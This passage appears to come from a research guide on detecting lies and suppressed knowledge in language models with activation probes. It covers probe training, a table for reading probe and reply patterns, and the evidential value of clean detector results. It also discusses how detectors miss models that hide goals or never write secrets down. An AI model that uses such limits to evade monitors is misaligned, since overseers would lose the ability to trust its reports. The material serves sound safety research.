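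### A procedure for a user with the weights

This user should begin with the same steps, since a probe's reading means little until there is something to compare it with.

1. Train a probe on many types of lie and several layers, with affirmative and negated statements in equal numbers. Jayabahu also recommends including examples in which the model deceives as well as ones in which it complies, if labelled examples exist.
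2. Keep some types of lie and some styles of wording out of the training, and test the probe on them.
3. Set the cut-off using honest replies by the same model to similar questions, not ordinary chat.
4. Freeze the probe and apply it to every wording, with and without pressure. Report a retrained probe's results beside it.

| Replies | Probe | What the user may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Always the same | Reads the answer as true | There is no sign of hiding. The model may be right, mistaken or playing a character whose beliefs the probe follows. |
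| Always the same | Reads the answer as false | This is a lead. The probe must first prove reliable on known answers under the same conditions. |
| Change with pressure | Favours the neutral answer throughout | This is the strongest case for suppression. |
| Change with pressure | Changes with the replies | The model may have changed its view for this conversation, or the probe may read what the model is about to say. |
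| Change with wording only | Favours one answer throughout | Unstable recall is likely. |
| Change with wording only | Changes too, or stays near 0.5 | Ignorance is likely, but a probe that is sensitive to wording would look the same. |

In the second and fourth rows, the user can also further train a copy of the model to be honest in general, as Casademunt and colleagues did. If the copy then gives the answer that the probe favoured, suppression becomes much more likely. If it still gives the original answer, the user should suspect the probe.

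The value of a clean result depends on what the user wants to claim. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak hope, that detectors will add useful evidence to other checks, from a strong hope, that they will support claims such as "there is less than a 5% chance that this model has a hidden goal". Suppose a user thinks there is a 20% chance that a model's denial is a lie, and a detector then classifies the denial as honest. If the detector is equally accurate on lies and honest replies, a balanced accuracy of 0.65 lowers that chance to about 12%, and 0.82 lowers it to about 5%. A probe that misses 6% of lies and wrongly flags 3% of honest replies, like the one in Hollinsworth and colleagues' test, would lower it to 1.5%, but only for lies that resemble the ones in that test.

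A second clean result lowers suspicion further if the two detectors tend to miss different lies. A reasoning judge and a follow-up question may both miss a model that never writes its secret down, so for such a model the second clean result adds little evidence.
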